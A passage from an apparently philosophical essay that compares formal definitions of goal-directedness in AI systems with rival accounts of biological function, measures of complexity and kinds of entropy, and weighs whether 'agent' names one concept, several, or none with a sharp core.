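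Nagel's formula and the etiological account can differ on which parts have functions. Okasha describes male fruit flies with a variant X chromosome whose genes stop them from producing any sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The flies produce far fewer viable sperm, but the variant spread because it benefits the X chromosome, so these genes have a function under the etiological account. They have none under Nagel's formula because they work against the fly's reproduction. Okasha concludes that biologists can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits mostly serve one overall purpose, which doesn't follow from every part having a function.

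### Trained programs and selected hearts

We can compare the accounts of function with Kenton and colleagues' causal test by returning to the frozen program that steers a robot to its charger. Suppose that, by an enormous coincidence, a random-number generator produced an identical program.

| Definition | Trained program | Identical random program |
|---|---|---|
| Causal test, program alone | Not an agent | Not an agent |
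| Causal test, with the creation process | The training process is an agent | No agent |
| Cummins's account | Steers the robot to the charger | Steers the robot to the charger |
| Wright's etiological account | Steers the robot to the charger | No function |

In both debates, the two programs get different verdicts only when their history is considered. The flies fit this pattern too. The causal test is whether heat would have affected size differently if being small in hot places had been harmful. Around Puerto Rico, being small in hot places is harmful, and heat has the same effect on size. The test therefore provides no evidence that the effect is an adaptation to drying, and under the etiological account the effect has no function.

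The parallel fails in the rows where history doesn't matter. Both programs have a function under Cummins's account, but neither is an agent under the causal test. MEG and the Bayesian test are closer counterparts to Cummins's account, because they score a program on what it does now, regardless of its origin.

The etiological account also assigns the function to the heart itself, so two biologists who use different concepts of function are still talking about the same heart. By contrast, when the causal test includes the history, it assigns agency to the training process and still not to the program.

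The etiological account also requires past success, while the causal test requires only that the creator would have responded to different circumstances. Suppose an engineer designs a smoke alarm that has never worked. The engineer would have designed it differently if smoke had different properties, so the alarm can count as an agent under the test. But the alarm isn't there because it detects smoke, so it has no function under Wright's formula. Cummins made the same point about artifacts in general, remarking that they exist at most because their designer believed they would work.

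Finally, etiological accounts explain how hearts can have functions even though nobody designed them. In a causal model that included natural selection, selection might count as an agent, since it would have produced different traits if those traits had affected reproduction differently. Few biologists would call selection an agent, and an etiological account can explain the heart's function without doing so.

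## Why complexity has many measures and no agreed definition

Philosophers of biology argue mainly about two concepts of function, whereas scientists have proposed dozens of measures of complexity. In the 1980s the physicist Heinz Pagels suggested to his student Seth Lloyd that they devise a single measure of complexity that could assign a number to anything. Lloyd recalls in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249* that he spent a month in a library basement at MIT and found that nearly every field had its own measures, which worked well there. He later gave a talk about 31 of them.

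Lloyd's list, *Measures of Complexity* (2001), groups the measures by how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. Difficulty of description is usually measured in bits, and difficulty of creation in time, energy or money. Measures of organisation cover how hard it is to describe a thing's structure and how much information its parts share.

People who study complex systems also disagree about what makes a system complex. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the related idea that wholes have properties their parts lack, recounts that the journal *Science* published eight survey articles on complex systems in 1999. The philosopher James Ladyman and his colleagues later found that each author associated complexity with different properties.

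### Four definitions

Let U be a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x measures difficulty of description:

K(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) over all programs p that make U print x.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures difficulty of creation. It counts the steps T(p) that a program takes, but only for programs that are nearly as short as possible:

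D_s(x) = the minimum of T(p) over all programs p that print x and have ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s.

The allowance s matters because the shortest program might be extremely slow, while another that is one bit longer runs quickly. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) illustrates depth with a protein. A program that stored the position of every part of the molecule and printed the list would be fast but very long. A much shorter program could calculate the structure from the laws of quantum chemistry, but it would take a long time to run. Only the shorter program counts toward the protein's depth.

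The other two definitions concern organisation. Statistical complexity, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, applies to a process that produces symbols one after another. Two past sequences belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. If P(s) is the share of the time that the process spends in state s, then

C = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s).

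Statistical complexity is the average amount of information about the past that one must store to predict the future as well as possible. For example, suppose a fair coin decides each second whether a light flashes, except that the light never flashes twice in a row. To predict the next second, one only needs to know whether the light has just flashed. It has just flashed a third of the time, so the statistical complexity is 0.92 bits.

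Murray Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity is the length of a description of a string's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. They treat a probability distribution E over strings as a theory of where x came from. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the theory, and H(E) is its entropy, which measures how much the theory leaves to chance. A good theory has to meet two conditions:

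1. x is typical of it: E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ)).
2. It wastes little information: K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

Here δ and Δ are tolerances that the user chooses. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

Lloyd applies the idea to the air in a room. Describing how every molecule moves would take about 10³⁰ bits, but the air's composition, temperature, pressure and chemistry might take only a hundred thousand. Lloyd says that deciding which features belong in the description requires stating a purpose. A biochemist would include a bacterium's metabolic reactions, while an ecologist might need only what it eats and what eats it. Ay and colleagues represent such decisions by restricting which theories are allowed. A restriction can raise the effective complexity but not lower it, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from.

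### A billion ones, a billion coin flips and pi

Lloyd compares Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth on three strings, and the table adds the other two measures.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Statistical complexity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion ones | Very low | Low | 0 | Very low |
| A billion coin flips | About a billion bits | Low | 0 | Very low |
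| The first billion binary digits of pi | Very low | Higher | 0, if the digits are statistically random | Very low |

A short program can print a billion ones in little more time than it takes to write them down. A record of a billion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, so its Kolmogorov complexity is close to the maximum. But printing a stored list is fast, so the string is shallow. The flips also fit a simple theory, that every string of that length is equally likely. Ay and colleagues prove that the effective complexity of such a string is at most about the logarithm of its length, here roughly 30 bits, plus smaller terms.

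Pi also has a short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Its effective complexity is low too, because a good theory can't be more than Δ bits longer than the shortest program for the string. Pi differs from the string of ones in how long its short program runs. Lloyd has in mind the ancient method of trapping a circle between polygons with more and more sides, which is slow. The running time of modern methods grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. If the allowance s is large enough to admit a program for one of these methods, pi is only modestly deeper than the coin flips.

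The statistical complexity of pi depends on an unproven conjecture that every block of digits appears in pi as often as it would by chance. Mathematicians think the conjecture is true, and Preuss, writing for Berkeley Lab in 2001, reported that two researchers had come closer to answering the age-old question of whether the digits are random. If the conjecture is true, anyone who estimated probabilities from the digits alone would find no difference between pi and coin flips, and would conclude that remembering earlier digits does not help predict later ones.

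So Kolmogorov complexity is far higher for the coin flips than for the other two strings, logical depth is highest for pi, and the two measures of organisation are low for all three. The orderings differ because the measures measure different things: the length of a program, its running time, the memory needed for prediction, and the length of a description of the regularities. In his lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly separates the bits needed to describe a system, the samples needed to learn a model of it and the operations needed to run the model, and calls the three "(pretty much) orthogonal".

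Effective complexity and logical depth are not wholly independent. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their length. They also prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must be astronomically deep, while a string below it can be shallow.

### What a measure is for

Many people who propose measures of complexity begin with the intuition that a perfect crystal and a gas are both simple, so a good measure should be zero for complete order and for complete randomness. Feldman and Crutchfield (1998), in *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, examined a measure that Ricardo López-Ruiz, Héctor Mancini and Xavier Calbet had built to have this property. It multiplies a distribution's entropy H by its distance from uniformity:

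C_LMC = H × Σ (p(y) − 1/N)²,

where N is the number of possible outcomes. The first factor is zero for a certain outcome and the second is zero when all outcomes are equally likely.

The measure behaves strangely between these extremes. Feldman and Crutchfield argue that independent coins have no structure, so they should score zero however many there are. Failing that, they say, six biased coins should score twice as much as three. For coins that land heads nine times in ten, the measure gives 0.60 for three coins, 0.81 for six, 0.18 for twenty and almost nothing for a hundred.

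One attempt to repair the measure used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution as the second factor. For long binary sequences, the result is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the entropy per symbol, so it depends only on how random the sequence is. A sequence that repeats one symbol and one that repeats a pattern of 1,729 symbols both have h = 0 and score zero, although the second takes more memory to produce. The second sequence's statistical complexity is log₂ 1,729, or about 10.8 bits.

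Physics already has many quantities that are zero at both extremes, such as the distance over which the parts of a magnet are correlated. Feldman and Crutchfield concluded that this requirement doesn't single out a measure, and made two further demands. A measure should have a clear interpretation, so that people know what it measures. Its inventors should also explain what they want to use it for and what questions it could help answer, because nobody can judge whether a measure is any good without knowing its purpose.

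*Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"*, by Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi, objected to a different measure that depends only on disorder, because it can't distinguish two structures that are equally disordered. The measure's inventors replied in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* that capturing structure is a useful role for a measure, but not the only one. They added that statistical complexity itself has several possible definitions for two-dimensional systems. The reply is a fair defence of having many measures, but a critic can still ask what the inventors' own measure is useful for.

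### Separate features or a single measure

Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that no number can measure complexity as such, because complexity is a collection of features. Some of these are conditions that produce complex behaviour: many parts, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the surroundings that keeps the system out of equilibrium. Others are products of these conditions, such as self-organisation, nested structure, memory and adaptive behaviour. A complex system has all the conditions and at least one product.

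Researchers can then measure each feature with a method that suits it. Entropy, for example, measures disorder. Experimenters have used it to show that the firing of a neuron in a fly's visual system becomes less disordered when the fly sees an image. Ecologists convert the entropy H of a mix of species into 2^H, which is the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Feedback has no direct measure, so researchers look for its effects or build it into a model and check whether the model reproduces what they observe.

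This approach can also correct mistakes about what a measure captures. Lloyd and Pagels intended thermodynamic depth to reflect the length of a system's history. But the measure grows at an entropy rate as one traces the history further back, so Wiesner and Ladyman class it as a measure of disorder.

Their claim that statistical complexity always increases with order is less convincing. Suppose each symbol in a binary sequence repeats the previous one with probability 0.51. The sequence is almost as unpredictable as coin flips, but the best prediction still depends on the last symbol, which is 0 or 1 equally often. Its statistical complexity is therefore 1 bit, the same as that of a sequence that alternates perfectly between 0 and 1. Statistical complexity measures how much memory the best prediction requires, however little that memory improves the prediction.

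The features are not completely separate either. Wiesner and Ladyman acknowledge that one statistical pattern, the power law, can be a sign of nonlinearity, nested structure, feedback or a lack of robustness. Their rule that a complex system must have all the conditions is itself a disputable definition of complexity.

Bennett defends a single measure, depth, in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). He argues that organised objects in nature contain evidence of a long causal history, which entropy-based measures generally miss. Depth is the running time of an object's shortest program. If that program is the object's most plausible explanation, its running time indicates how much work went into producing the object. In 1988 Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so depth can increase only slowly, as one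 would expect of the organisation that evolution produces. Flipping coins, by contrast, quickly raises Kolmogorov complexity. Wiesner and Ladyman grant that depth combines order and history, but object that it is impractical, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and the beginning of a system's history is not well defined.

Shalizi prefers statistical complexity. In his *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* (2003), he explains that the properties of causal states follow from requiring the states to predict as well as possible while storing no more information than this takes. Deriving the measure from a task is a stronger argument than appealing to crystals and gases. It establishes that statistical complexity is the right measure of the memory needed for prediction. But someone who doubts that a long repeating pattern is complex can accept this argument and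 still deny that "complexity" means the memory needed for prediction.

*Stochastic Process Turing Machines* (Wolpert and Scharnhorst, 2024) objects that Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth and similar measures assume a deterministic computer, while real processes involve chance. Its proposed framework combines computers that make random choices with a probability distribution over their inputs. This is a real gap in those measures, but not in statistical complexity, which Crutchfield and Young defined for random processes from the start.

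### Uses and tests

Some measures of complexity are useful whether or not they capture the ordinary meaning of the word. Kolmogorov complexity has applications in mathematics and computer science, even though it is highest for random strings. Researchers have calculated statistical complexity for atmospheric turbulence, protein configurations and the firing of rat neurons. Effective complexity had fewer known applications in 2008, when Ay and colleagues hoped that their formal version would help people find applications in mathematics.

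The definitions of goal-directedness also answer different questions, but most of them are closer to effective complexity in how little they have been used. The Bayesian test is a partial exception, because Langosco and colleagues applied it, though only to scripted paths. Goal-directedness also differs from biological function, where researchers were already using both concepts of function before philosophers defined them.

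Shalizi is harsher in his notes *Complexity Measures* (1999, updated 2025), where he writes that a new measure of complexity appears every few months and that these quantities are "almost never related to any other variable". A measure that agrees with intuition about crystals and gases but is connected to nothing else can't help explain when or how things become complex. He lists questions a good measure might help answer, such as whether people are more complex than termite mounds, whether any organism is more complex than a hurricane, and whether living things have tended to become more complex over time.

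Much of the evidence for definitions of goal-directedness also comes from cases where people already had an opinion, such as rocks, thermostats and mice, or from gridworlds where the experimenters had chosen the goal. MacDermott and colleagues found that MEG falls as an agent moves more randomly, but a measure of this kind is almost bound to do that. Everitt and colleagues came closer to what Shalizi asks for when they compared their scores with a separate test of persistence, but their score isn't one of the five definitions. A comparable test of MEG would check whether systems that score high in one set of mazes keep pursuing the same goal in new mazes.

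## How the different entropies are related by theorems

Entropy, like complexity, has many definitions, but mathematicians have proved how most of them are related. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, describe more than a dozen versions from information theory, physics, the study of dynamical systems and the geometry of fractals. Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865 for a quantity in the theory of heat. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, repeats the story that John von Neumann advised Shannon to use the word for his measure of uncertainty, partly because few people know what entropy is, so Shannon would win every argument.

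### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. Four entropies, all measured in bits, describe a toss of this coin and a toss of a fair coin.

| Entropy | Question | Biased coin | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley | How many outcomes are possible? | 1 | 1 |
| Shannon | How much storage does an outcome need, on average over a long run? | 0.469 | 1 |
| Collision | How likely are two tosses to match? | 0.286 | 1 |
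| Minimum | How likely is the best guess to be right? | 0.152 | 1 |

Two tosses of the biased coin match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, for example, and −log₂ 0.82 = 0.286. All four entropies belong to a family introduced by Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of order α is

H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α).

Setting α = 2 gives collision entropy. The formula is undefined at α = 1, but it approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. As α falls to 0, it approaches Hartley entropy, which ignores the probabilities of the possible outcomes. As α grows without limit, it approaches min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. The four entropies are equal if and only if every possible outcome is equally likely.

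The entropies answer different questions, so nobody has to decide which one is the coin's real uncertainty. Suppose a program gives half its users the password "password" and everyone else a random 100-bit string. The Shannon entropy is 51 bits, which is the right figure for someone storing a long list of these passwords. The min-entropy is 1 bit, which is the right figure for someone worried about thieves, because a thief's first guess will work half the time.

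### Gases and trajectories

In physics, the Boltzmann entropy of a gas depends on how many exact states, or microstates, look the same as its actual one on a large scale:

S_B = k log(volume of the set of microstates that look the same).

Here k is a constant that sets the units. The Gibbs entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution ρ over microstates is:

S_G = −k ∫ ρ log ρ.

Boltzmann's count leads to Shannon's formula. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to put 900 of 1,000 molecules in the left half of a box and 100 in the right. The base-2 logarithm of that count is about 464 bits, or 0.464 bits per molecule. With more molecules in the same proportions, the figure per molecule approaches 0.469, the Shannon entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

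The other two entropies apply to a system that changes step by step under a fixed rule. To find the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, one divides the possible states into finitely many cells, records which cell the system occupies at each step, and calculates the record's long-run Shannon entropy per step. The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is the least upper bound of this value over all such divisions, and it measures how much new information each step can provide.

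Topological entropy measures how fast the rule scatters states, without using probabilities. Its definition starts with a covering of the states by open regions, which exclude their boundaries and may overlap. An n-step itinerary lists one region for each step, and N_n is the smallest number of itineraries such that every starting state follows at least one of them. Topological entropy is the highest long-run value of (log₂ N_n)/n over all such coverings.

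For example, let a state be an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and let the rule delete the first toss. If the biased coin produced the sequence, the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is 0.469 bits per step. The topological entropy is 1 bit per step, because either face can come next. The rule is deterministic, as are Newton's laws. Frigg and Werndl recount that Kolmogorov expected his measure to separate random processes from deterministic ones, and that the discovery that some Newtonian systems have positive entropy was a big surprise.

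### The axiom that Rényi weakened

Shannon showed that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give them as follows:

1. Entropy changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all outcomes are equally likely, entropy increases with their number.
3. If one splits a choice into two successive choices, the total entropy is that of the first choice plus the average entropy of the second.

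The last condition, branching, rules out most alternatives to Shannon's entropy. A choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is equivalent to a fair coin flip followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Shannon's entropy is 1.46 bits either way. Collision entropy is 1.36 bits for the single choice but 1.42 for the two stages, so it violates branching.

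Rényi kept a weaker requirement, that the entropies of independent experiments add. He observed that many other quantities also satisfy this, including averages of his own entropies, so additivity doesn't single out his family either. He added a postulate about how to average the values of −log₂ p across outcomes. An ordinary average gives Shannon's entropy, and an exponential average gives the other orders.

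Someone choosing between Shannon's entropy and another of Rényi's entropies can therefore ask whether the task requires branching. The theorem about optimization measures is less helpful, since only rescaled gains in expected utility satisfy its six conditions. Shannon thought his theorem was unnecessary to his theory, and said that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications.

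### Long runs and short programs

One of those implications is the asymptotic equipartition property. If we toss the biased coin n times and calculate −(1/n) log₂ of the probability of the exact sequence we get, the result is close to 0.469 with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. About 95 per cent of the time, it falls between 0.41 and 0.53 with 1,000 tosses, and between 0.467 and 0.471 with a million.

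Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ have nearly all the probability. A good code gives these sequences short labels and the rest longer ones. By Shannon's coding theorem, the best code needs between 469 and 470 bits on average. The most likely sequence is all heads, with probability 2⁻¹⁵², so the minimum entropy is 152 bits.

The tosses don't have to be independent. *Quantum entropy and complexity* (2017) uses the general version, the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem, which holds for ergodic processes, where almost every long run has the statistics of the whole process. If someone picks either a fair coin or a two-headed one at random and then tosses it forever, the process isn't ergodic. Its entropy is 0.5 bits per toss, but every run takes either 1 bit per toss to describe or almost none.

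Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string and requires no probabilities, yet it has a precise connection to Shannon entropy. Let f be a distribution that a program can compute, H(f) its entropy and K(f) the length of the shortest program that computes it. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

0 ≤ Σ f(x)K(x) − H(f) ≤ K(f) + c,

where c depends only on the choice of universal computer. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest programs for strings form a code, and no code does better on average than the entropy. The right-hand one holds because a program can describe f and then give the string's label in a good code for f. For the biased coin, the description of f is short, so average complexity is close to entropy.

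The upper limit on the gap depends on the distribution through K(f), and it can be very large. Suppose a source always sends the same patternless string of a million bits. The source's entropy is zero because the receiver learns nothing, but the string's complexity is about a million bits. The theorem still holds because a program that computes this distribution must contain the string, so K(f) is also about a million bits. With a limit that large, the theorem no longer implies that entropy and complexity are close.

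### Theorems about trajectories

The variational principle connects the two entropies of dynamical systems. Topological entropy equals the highest Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy (strictly, the least upper bound) over all probability distributions that the rule leaves unchanged. The theorem requires the rule to be continuous and the set of states to be compact, which for states on a line means that the set is bounded and includes its limit points. In the coin example, the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy depends on the coin's bias, and the fair coin gives 1 bit, which is the highest value possible even for processes with memory.

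A theorem of this kind doesn't give the two entropies the same meaning. Frigg and Werndl argue that the two definitions are analogous only in mathematical form, and that topological entropy doesn't measure information. They consider reading it as a Hartley entropy, which also doesn't use probabilities, but reject this because, they say, the regions in a covering are never mutually exclusive, except when a single region covers everything. Their doubt is reasonable in general, since the claim is true of connected spaces such as a line segment. But the claim is false for sequences of coin tosses, where "starts with heads" and "starts with tails" are mutually exclusive regions that meet the definition, and topological entropy is the Hartley entropy per toss.

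Brudno's theorem equates a system's Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy with the Kolmogorov complexity per step of almost every trajectory, provided the system is ergodic and meets certain other conditions. *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits* (2021) notes that Brudno proved this only for systems of symbol sequences, and stated it only for the upper limit of the complexity per step. *Recurrence, dimensions and Lyapunov exponents* reports that White later proved the same for the lower limit, so the complexity per step converges to the entropy.

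"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could produce the binary digits of pi, whose complexity per digit falls to zero. The theorem divides complexity by the length of the trajectory, so the choice of universal computer makes no difference. In the Bayesian test, that choice permanently affects how high the odds that the system is an agent can go.

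### The dispute over Gibbs and Boltzmann

*Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two physical entropies agree to leading order for a large system in thermal equilibrium. They can differ away from equilibrium. Suppose n molecules of a thin gas fill the left half of an insulated box and someone removes the partition. Once the gas has spread out, its Boltzmann entropy has increased by nk log 2. But if ρ follows the laws of mechanics, Liouville's theorem implies that the Gibbs entropy stays constant, which seems to contradict the second law of thermodynamics.

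Gibbs suggested averaging ρ over small cells, which gives an entropy that can increase, though Frigg and Werndl caution that determining when it does is difficult. Some who identify entropy with the Gibbs formula think Clausius overstated the second law, while others think Liouville's theorem doesn't describe the relevant change. Edwin Jaynes took ρ to represent what we know about the gas, so entropy measures the knowledge we lack.

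Goldstein and colleagues favour Boltzmann's definition. They argue that each classical gas has an exact state but no particular ρ, and that heat flows from hot to cold regardless of what anyone knows. Landsman, whose history is more neutral, says that the differences between Boltzmann and Gibbs remain to be sorted out. As with AlphaGo's frozen network, both sides can accept the facts, which here are the calculation for the gas in the box. They disagree about which quantity the second law concerns.

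Some of the confusion is only about terminology. For example, *Resolving the debate about proposed expressions for the classical entropy* (2017), which belongs to a separate debate, uses "Gibbs entropy" to mean the logarithm of the volume of states below a given energy.

### Three marks of orderly pluralism

Outside this dispute, having many entropies causes little trouble because people know when the entropies agree, each has its own use, and people can use theorems to turn results about one into results about another. The definitions of goal-directedness only partly meet these conditions.

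The four-button example showed conditions under which optimization power and the Bayesian test each agree with MEG. Nobody has found comparable conditions for Flint's definition and the causal test, which gave opposite results for both the arm on a spring and the machine that locks its arm in place.

Each definition of goal-directedness can be used to answer a different question, such as how hard a result would be to match by chance or whether a system would adapt. An engineer can use a Shannon entropy of 469 bits to decide how much storage to buy, and a thief's chances depend on minimum entropy, but no decision yet depends in this way on a system's MEG or on whether it passes the causal test. The closest case is Langosco and colleagues' use of the Bayesian test on scripted paths.

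The rarest theorems are those that let us use a result about one definition to get a result about another. Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary long trajectory, but once someone has computed the system's Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, Brudno's theorem gives the rate at which complexity grows along almost all trajectories. Among the definitions of goal-directedness, Cramér's theorem links optimization power to MEG for repeated choices that do better than chance. No such theorem links any of the scores to Flint's definition or the causal test.

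The definitions need different information about a system, but that alone doesn't rule out a theorem relating them. Shannon entropy requires a distribution and Kolmogorov complexity a single string, yet theorems relate the two by adding conditions and averaging or allowing rare exceptions. A modest result of this kind holds for the panel of buttons. If a system has time to adapt and then gets the highest possible MEG for earning points, with the optional minus sign, under every arrangement of the points, it must change its choice when the best button changes, so it meets the first part of the causal test. The second part is whether the system stops responding once its choice no longer affects the points. MEG is zero in that case whatever the system does, so even perfect scores in every other case don't settle the second part.

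## One unfinished concept, several concepts, or none with a sharp core

All three readings of the disagreement remain open because so few theorems connect the definitions. Each reading rests on an argument with premises one can doubt.

### The case for one unfinished concept

The argument for a single concept runs as follows:

1. The definitions agree about clear cases.
2. Later definitions repair faults in earlier ones.
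3. Rival definitions that agree about clear cases and keep improving are probably approaching one concept.

Most of the definitions agree that a rock on a beach isn't goal-directed and that a mouse that follows the cheese wherever it moves is. This is weak evidence that they share one concept, because different concepts often share their clear cases. On both etiological and dispositional accounts of function, an ordinary heart's function is to pump, but the accounts differ on a heart that can't. The definitions of goal-directedness also disagree about AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues consider a clear case of an agent.

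Several definitions did begin as fixes to earlier ones. Flint's excludes the bottle cap, the causal test excludes the rock that fits a pipe by luck, and MEG doesn't need mechanism variables. But some fixes bring back problems that others had solved. MEG, for example, again can't distinguish a system that fits by luck from one that would adapt.

Combining two definitions can preserve both repairs. Suppose the points on the panel of four buttons (3, 2, 1 and 0) are rearranged so that each button has each value once across four arrangements. A machine that finds the best button every time has a MEG of 2 bits in all four. A machine with its arm stuck on one button scores 2, 0.15, −0.15 and −2 bits, where negative scores mean worse than random, so its average is zero. Averaging MEG over interventions, which is roughly what MacDermott and colleagues left to future work, therefore separates the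 two machines as the causal test does. It would also lower the score of AlphaGo's network, which doesn't adapt, and anyone who accepts Orseau and colleagues' verdict on the network would consider that a new fault.

Some recent work still aims at a single definition. Bent sets minimum requirements for an agent and rates the systems that meet them on five scales: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, complexity of goals, and coherence over time. Purely reactive systems don't meet the requirements, so AlphaGo's network is not an agent by this definition either, this time because it doesn't plan. Bent's history of the word gives little reason to expect convergence. Bent's complaint is much the same as the one Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings made thirty years earlier, in 1995, when they wrote that "agent" defied attempts at a universally accepted definition and warned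 that it might become a "noise term".

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity is a reward for reaching situations that the system predicts badly. Empowerment measures how much control the system's actions give it over what it will sense later. Someone in a room with four unlocked doors to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone in a locked room has none. Kapelko admits that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds", and its central formula needs correcting. The formula has the agent minimise a weighted sum that includes its empowerment, so with positive weights the agent would do better by giving up control.

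Kapelko's 2026 proposal also requires that no short formula can describe an agent's behaviour, whereas the Bayesian test of 2018 treats a short goal as evidence of an agent. This difference suggests that the field is not converging.

### How computability converged

Computability is the best precedent for competing definitions converging on one concept. In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to say exactly which functions of whole numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules. An early candidate, the primitive recursive functions, was too narrow. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had described a function that anyone can calculate by rule, given enough time, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

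Three wider definitions followed. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which calculating means substituting one expression into another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used the general recursive functions, whose values one can derive from a set of equations. Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions. The proofs work by translating one definition into another. For every Turing machine, for example, there is a lambda expression that reproduces its calculation, and vice versa.

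The equivalence was one reason to accept the definitions, but three definitions could all be wrong in the same way. Gödel doubted Church's proposal until Turing's analysis of the steps a person takes when calculating by rule persuaded him.

Nothing similar is in sight for goal-directedness. The definitions of computability all classify functions of whole numbers, so it makes sense to ask whether they always agree. The definitions of goal-directedness classify different kinds of objects, namely outcomes, dynamics, records, causal models and policies. One could describe a system fully enough for all of them to apply, but the stuck arm shows that they disagree even then. The present definitions are therefore not equivalent, and they could converge only if someone changed at least one of them.

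The repairs to definitions of goal-directedness have also followed a different pattern from the one in computability, where the move from primitive recursive to general recursive functions added Ackermann's function without losing any earlier case. And even in computability, the definitions agree only about which functions a method can calculate. Two equivalent methods may need very different numbers of steps. Most measures of goal-directedness give degrees, so they would have to agree about more than the definitions of computability do.

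### The case for several concepts

The argument for several concepts starts from the differences between the definitions:

1. The definitions take different inputs and answer different questions.
2. Once people stop using the disputed word, they have nothing left to disagree about.
3. Each definition picks out something worth studying.

Two definitions can use different inputs and still measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer relies on the expansion of a liquid and an infrared one on radiation, but both count as measuring temperature because they agree once calibrated. The definitions of goal-directedness don't always agree, so they are not just different instruments for measuring the same thing.

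David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to test the claim that only a word is in dispute. Roughly, he calls a dispute verbal if people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what some word in it means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People agree about where the man and the squirrel are, but disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round the squirrel means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it.

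To apply the test, one bans the disputed word and looks for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal. When the parties have offered rival definitions, one can give each definition its own word, such as "agent₁" and "agent₂", and ask whether the parties still disagree about either.

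We can define an agent₁ as a system whose behaviour we can predict better from a short goal than from mechanical rules, and an agent₂ as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Orseau and colleagues can then agree with Kenton and colleagues that AlphaGo's network is an agent₁ but not an agent₂. Judging by their published arguments, they don't disagree about anything else to do with the network.

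Kapelko starts from a paradox. Some writers hold that an agent must be unpredictable and others that it is an optimizer, but an ideal optimizer would be predictable. This paradox also disappears if we use a separate word for each concept, since nobody has given a reason why one system must be both.

Other disputes remain when the contested word is dropped. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimizer" for systems that search internally, while Demski applies it to thermostats too. Demski suspects that a powerful system that runs no search could still do serious harm by steering the world toward a bad outcome. Anyone who thinks that only internal search is dangerous disagrees with him about a matter of fact, however "optimizer" is defined. Similarly, people who argue about whether intelligent AI will be goal-directed can drop the term and still disagree about whether such an AI would keep working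 toward one outcome as its circumstances changed.

Chalmers allows an exception for some disputes that may be about the world even though the two sides have no simpler words in which to state them. For example, two people might agree on everything about a mouse except whether it is conscious. Someone could claim that goals are like this, and that after all the facts about behaviour, mechanism and history there is a further fact about whether the network really wants to win. But Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and use but not about whether it is a car, their dispute is verbal. A claim about what the network really wants may also be a claim about whether it is conscious, which none of the five definitions tries to settle.

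Chalmers considers pluralism the default for most philosophical terms. He recommends asking which jobs one wants a concept to do, and which properties can do them, instead of asking what the thing "really is". The weakest part of the pluralist argument is its premise that each definition is worth having, since few have yet proved useful outside the examples their inventors chose. The limit in mathematics shows what a successful definition looks like. Chalmers regards the work of defining a limit as real progress because the concept has so many uses, including in characterising derivatives and continuous functions.

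### The case for no sharp core

The third argument is about what the ordinary idea of a goal leaves open:

1. Verdicts depend on choices of variables, priors and baselines that the idea of a goal does not settle.
2. Plausible requirements for a definition conflict.
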